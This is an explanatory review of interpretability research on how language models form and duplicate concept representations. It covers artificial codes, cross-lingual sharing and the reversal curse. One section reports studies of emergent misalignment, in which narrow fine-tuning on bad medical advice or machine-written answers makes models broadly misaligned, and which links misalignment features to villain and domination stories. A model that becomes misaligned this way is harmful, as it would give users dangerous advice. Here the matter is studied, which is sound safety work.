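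The SCAN experiment shows that coverage changes the angles, since the team controlled coverage. The link from angles to errors is only a correlation. Some other factor may make a combination hard and also bring the directions together. One could test the link by moving two directions apart in a trained model and checking whether it makes fewer errors. The models kept the concepts separate even at low coverage, because "jump" and "walk" always require different outputs. Coverage affected how well the models separated concepts that training forced them to distinguish.

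### How bundles could form in pretraining

The simplest explanation is that validity and plausibility rarely disagree in ordinary text. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that most valid arguments people write also have true premises, so a model gets little practice with valid arguments for false conclusions. Suppose a text presents an argument with a plausible conclusion and then calls it valid or invalid. If half of such arguments are valid, a model that ignores validity loses 0.69 nats per verdict on average. If 99% are valid, it loses only 0.056, and if 99.9% are, 0.008. Learning to separate validity from plausibility then reduces the loss much less, although training still forces the distinction.

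Fiction and commentary could link different kinds of bad behaviour in the same way, since a villain who poisons people usually also lies and wants power. A network that learns broad distinctions first would then learn a general good–bad contrast before the differences among kinds of badness. To look for the source of their misalignment features, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each document activated each feature. Stories of villains, domination and harmful agency recurred among the top documents. The researchers used this collection as a stand-in for the models' training data because the developers haven't published it.

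Yet fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. So the form of an assistant's answer or the style of machine-written text must matter as well as the content. The experiment also shows which documents activate a feature once the model has learned it, and these may not be the documents that created it.

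Soligo and colleagues found that their general misalignment direction changes predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one does, for a change of the same size. This suggests that a general contrast between good and bad is useful for predicting ordinary text, which may be why models learn that direction so easily during fine-tuning. But they ran no pretraining experiments, so this explanation is untested. Researchers could test it directly by training small models from scratch on stories, giving each model a different share of characters who give dangerous medical advice but are otherwise decent. Fine-tuning each model on bad medical advice would then show whether pretraining on more such characters keeps the misalignment narrow.

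## Where models store one concept several times

A language model can learn the same structure separately for each form in which it appears in the training text, and the training loss doesn't penalise the duplicates. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, call this failure *compartmentalization*. In the worst case, a model trained on English and Swahili would have two unrelated kind–cruel directions, and what it learned about kindness in one language would not help it in the other.

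### The same text in several codes

English and Swahili differ in much more than their words, so a failure to share between them could have many causes. Howe and Wingate therefore made codes that differ only in their symbols. They copied a vocabulary of V = 16,384 tokens c times, so that token t of the original has the number

jV + t

in code j, where j runs from 0 to c − 1. If "kind" is token 500 in code 0, it is token 16,884 in code 1. Each version starts with its own random embedding and unembedding vectors. The team wrote each passage in one code and used all the codes equally often. The codes have the same grammar, facts and word frequencies but no tokens in common, so the only clue that they match is the pattern of the text itself.

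The team trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, on about 131 billion tokens of web text. They defined the *slowdown* as the number of training steps a model with c codes needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number a one-code model needs. At 41.9 million parameters, the slowdown with eight codes was 5.0 at a loss of 4.5 nats, and more codes meant a larger slowdown throughout training.

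The final loss also rose with the number of codes at all six model sizes. With 14.7 million parameters, it was 3.932 nats for one code and 0.154 nats higher for two, which means the model typically gave the correct token a probability about 14% lower. At about a billion parameters, two codes still raised the loss by about 0.15 nats.

When a model is trained on English in two codes, it seems to learn each code more slowly because the two compete for the model's capacity, not because each has less text. Howe and Wingate gave English half of the training data and varied the other half. When the other half was Russian, or English in a second code, the model did worse on English than the one-code baseline. When the other half was random tokens, which have little structure to learn and so take up little capacity, the model did about as well as the baseline despite training on only half as much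 English.

### A solution that training misses

Extra codes don't have to slow learning. When the team gave each token the same starting vectors in every code and then let training change them freely, models with two or eight codes learned as fast as the one-code baseline. The team also copied the token vectors of a fully trained one-code model to make two, four or eight codes. The loss jumped at first but returned to the one-code level within 20,000 further steps, 2% of the original training. The same layers can therefore handle eight codes without a higher loss, but training from unrelated starting vectors doesn't reach this solution.

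An earlier study by Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024), suggests why. They used the same construction to make "clones" of English, and trained models with 85 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens. A model trained on all the text in a single language reached a *perplexity* (the exponential of the average loss) of 21.9.

| Clone's share of the text | Perplexity, all clones in one model | Perplexity, model trained on this share alone |
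|---|---|---|
| 50%, beside one clone with 50% | 26.1 | 25.3 |
| 10%, beside one clone with 90% | 32.8 | 48.4 |
| 10%, beside nine clones with 10% each | about 35.6 | 48.4 |

Two equally common clones did slightly worse together than they would have in separate models, but a rare clone benefited greatly from a common one. In the balanced model, matching tokens had embeddings with an average cosine of only 0.02, and the gradients from the same passage in the two clones had a cosine of 0.07, so an update that improved the model on one clone barely helped with the other. With a 90:10 split, the cosines were 0.28 and 0.53. A plausible explanation is that the model learns the common clone first, and the easiest way to predict the rare one is then to connect its tokens to existing features.

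The model also shared some of what it learned across ten equal clones, since it did much better on each than a model trained on a tenth of the text. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that it shares because it doesn't have room for ten separate copies. But the gap between 35.6 and 21.9 shows that the sharing was far from complete.

### Attempts to merge the codes

Howe and Wingate added translations, in which a passage appears first in one code and then in another. The 14.7-million-parameter models learned to translate almost perfectly, with a loss below 0.04 nats on the translated half. With most numbers of codes, however, their loss on ordinary text did not improve. It improved suddenly only with eight codes, once there was enough translated text. The same happened at a billion parameters, where the extra loss with eight codes fell from 0.35–0.44 nats to 0.19–0.24 when half of the data was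 translations.

The translation task may be too easy to force a model to share features between the two codes. Each token in one code has exactly one counterpart in the other, in the same order, so the model can translate by looking up one token at a time, without connecting the features it uses to predict ordinary text in each code.

Weight decay by itself changed the final loss by less than 0.03 nats, even though two copies of a concept need more weights than one. Combined with translations in 75% of the data, it made the improvement appear at six codes instead of eight, but had no effect at five.

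The most direct remedy was a *contrastive objective*, an extra loss that rewards the model for giving the same passage similar middle-layer activations in two codes. If s₊ is the similarity between the two versions and the other s_k are similarities to different passages, a standard form of this loss is

−ln [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ) ]

where the sum includes the matching version and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar passages. The results were:

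| Codes | Extra loss without the objective (nats) | Extra loss with it (nats) | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.160 | none |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 26% |
| 6 | about 0.37 | 0.063 | 83% |
| 8 | about 0.42 | 0.067 | 84% |

The failure at two codes depends on how many passages are compared at a time. These runs compared 32, but with 512 the objective recovered about 43% of the gap. The formula suggests a reason. If τ is 0.1, the matching version has a similarity of 0.9, and every other passage has a similarity of 0.1, then the loss is 0.01 with 32 passages but 0.16 with 512. Training with 512 passages therefore keeps pushing the two codes together after training with 32 has nearly stopped doing so.

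Howe and Wingate don't explain why the remedies work better with more codes. A reasonable guess is that capacity is limited, and merging eight copies frees more of it than merging two. Nearly all of these results come from one training run per setting, so the exact number of codes at which a remedy starts to work may not be reliable.

### Shared concepts in real languages

Models trained on real languages share concepts between languages, at least in part. Anthropic reports features in its Claude models that are common to English, French and Chinese. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested sharing in EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained mainly on European languages. They averaged the model's activations while it translated the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages. They then asked it to translate the Estonian word for "skirt"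 into French, and replaced the activations at that word with the average for "mill". If the model writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the average must carry a meaning that the model can express in French, even though French contributed nothing to the average.

In tests on 256 pairs of nouns, the method produced the intended word about as often as ordinary translation, or more often, for most language pairs and checkpoints. It also changed which sense of an ambiguous word the model chose. French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and the model's English translation changed from "avocado" to "attorney" because other languages don't use one word for both. The method worked less well for rare words.

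Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found that languages came to share neurons more slowly in BLOOM, an older family of multilingual models. For each of 200 concepts, they ranked neurons by how well their activity predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. In the 560-million-parameter model, the top 500 neurons for a concept overlapped little between languages early in training. By the end, about a sixth were the same in any two languages. When the researchers activated the "earthquake" neurons identified from Spanish text, the model wrote about earthquakes mostly in Spanish at step 10,000 but mostly in English at step 400,000.

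*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also reports that multilingual models consolidate their features across languages during training. Körner's team found little sign of an earlier stage with separate concepts for each language, but they may have missed it because their 26 checkpoints over 4 trillion tokens are about 150 billion tokens apart on average. The two measures also differ, since languages can share directions without sharing individual neurons.

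Directions for language identity give less direct evidence. Marinov and colleagues found a common component in the steps from words in one language to their translations in another. If the step from English to French were the same vector d for every word, the kind–cruel difference would be the same in both languages:

(u_kind + d) − (u_cruel + d) = u_kind − u_cruel

The steps from words to their French translations share a component but needn't be equal, and the rest of each step could be large enough to give French its own kind–cruel direction. Adding the language directions to activations shifted word probabilities as expected but gave little control over the text the models wrote.

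A model that uses the same representation of a concept across languages may still not share facts between them. Howe and Wingate cite a 2025 benchmark by Goldman and colleagues in which leading models of the time, answering without extended reasoning, were asked in one language about facts that Wikipedia covered only in another, and consistently failed to recall them. A model could have one representation of "mill" and still store a particular mill's history in a form it can retrieve only when asked in Polish.

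### Vocabulary, balance and scale

Oddly, real languages share more than perfect copies of English do. One difference is that real languages have some tokens in common, such as names, numbers and loanwords, which can act as anchors. Schäfer's team tested these anchors by training models on English and French, first with separate vocabularies and then with the matching tokens merged. When French made up a tenth of the text, merging lowered perplexity on French from 31.9 to 29.0. Equal starting vectors, which removed the disadvantage of extra codes altogether, act like an anchor for every word.

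Anchors can't be the whole explanation, because Riemenschneider and Frank found strong similarities among Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related but have different scripts. Shared tokens can even do harm. Howe and Wingate trained small models on invented facts about 15,000 people, presented as biographies, as questions and answers, or as both. Recall in the biography format was 83.8% after training on biographies alone, 51.5% with both formats in separate vocabularies, and 18.8% with both in one vocabulary. They had chosen enough people to fill the model's capacity, and the question format, which the model answered almost perfectly, took up most of it.

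Translations in natural data may also be more useful than those between artificial codes, because a model can't translate real sentences by replacing each token with its counterpart. EuroLLM translated better, especially in less common languages, after its developers added text aligned across many languages. They also increased the share of high-quality text, so the translations may not explain all of the improvement.

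An unequal mix of languages helped the clones, but it doesn't seem necessary for real languages to share representations. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports shared internal circuits even in models trained without a dominant language. In the English–French experiment, the rarer language benefited from the common one, but unequal shares did not bring the two languages' representations closer.

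Howe and Wingate found less sharing in their own multilingual case. They trained models with 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia, with either a shared vocabulary or a separate one for each language. On English text, the two kinds of model had similar losses, both higher than that of a model trained only on English. They conclude that small models mostly compartmentalize the two languages early in training. This is reasonable if separate vocabularies prevent sharing, as they largely did for the artificial codes, but the team did not check this for English and Chinese. The runs were also short, at 5,000 steps, and larger models were more undertrained.

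Increasing a model's size could make it more or less likely to merge duplicates. A larger model is under less pressure to merge them, but Schäfer's team found that larger models gained more from an unequal mix of clones. No one has trained a model much larger than a billion parameters on artificial codes, so it is unclear whether size alone would eventually merge the duplicates.

### The reversal curse

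A model may also store one fact separately for each direction in which text states it. A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is". Berglund and colleagues named this failure the *reversal curse* in 2023. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't always give a statement that follows from the original. A fair test therefore needs the correct inverse relation.

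Training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" rewards the model for predicting "Mary Stone" after "Tom Smith's wife is", but not for predicting "Tom Smith" after "Mary Stone's husband is". *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) attributes the failure to learn the reverse to asymmetric weights. In a simplified transformer, strengthening the link from A to B need not strengthen the link from B to A. This explains why a model doesn't learn the inverse from one sentence, but not why a model that has seen thousands of couples described both ways fails to learn the general rule.

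Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested this with invented entities and six pairs of inverse relations. The training data gave every fact in both directions for one group of entities but in only one direction for a second group, and the models had to supply the missing direction. When each entity was a single token with its own vector, ordinary transformers did well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When each entity had a two-token name, with first and last names that other entities also used, accuracy was 0.0%.

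Wang and Sun suggest that the model fails to *bind*, or connect, its different representations of one person. It builds its representation of Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name, but in its upper layers when it is about to write her name. If the two are unconnected, the model can't use what it learned about her as an answer when she is the subject of a question. This would be a form of compartmentalization, with one copy of the person for each role.

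They also blame interference between similar names. Let α and β be the hidden activations that two names produce, and let g_a and g_b be the gradients for the two people's representations. A training step of size η changes the first person's representation by

Δa = −η |α|² g_a − η (α · β) g_b

If |α|² is 1 and α · β is 0.5, the first person's representation also moves by half of the correction meant for the second.

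To test the first idea, they used a contrastive loss to train models to predict the next entity's internal representation instead of its name. These models learned to reverse facts, but did worse when they had more layers or when more people shared a first or last name. Adding a memory layer that gives each full name a nearly separate vector greatly improved them. The same layer did not help an ordinary language model, which suggests that the missing connection between roles is the more basic problem.

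The experiment supports this explanation for invented facts, but the remedy requires knowing in advance where the model represents each entity. The memory layer is also designed for entities that have exactly one name. If the same city appears in a text as both "Paris" and "the French capital", the layer would tend to give it two vectors, creating the duplication the design is meant to prevent.
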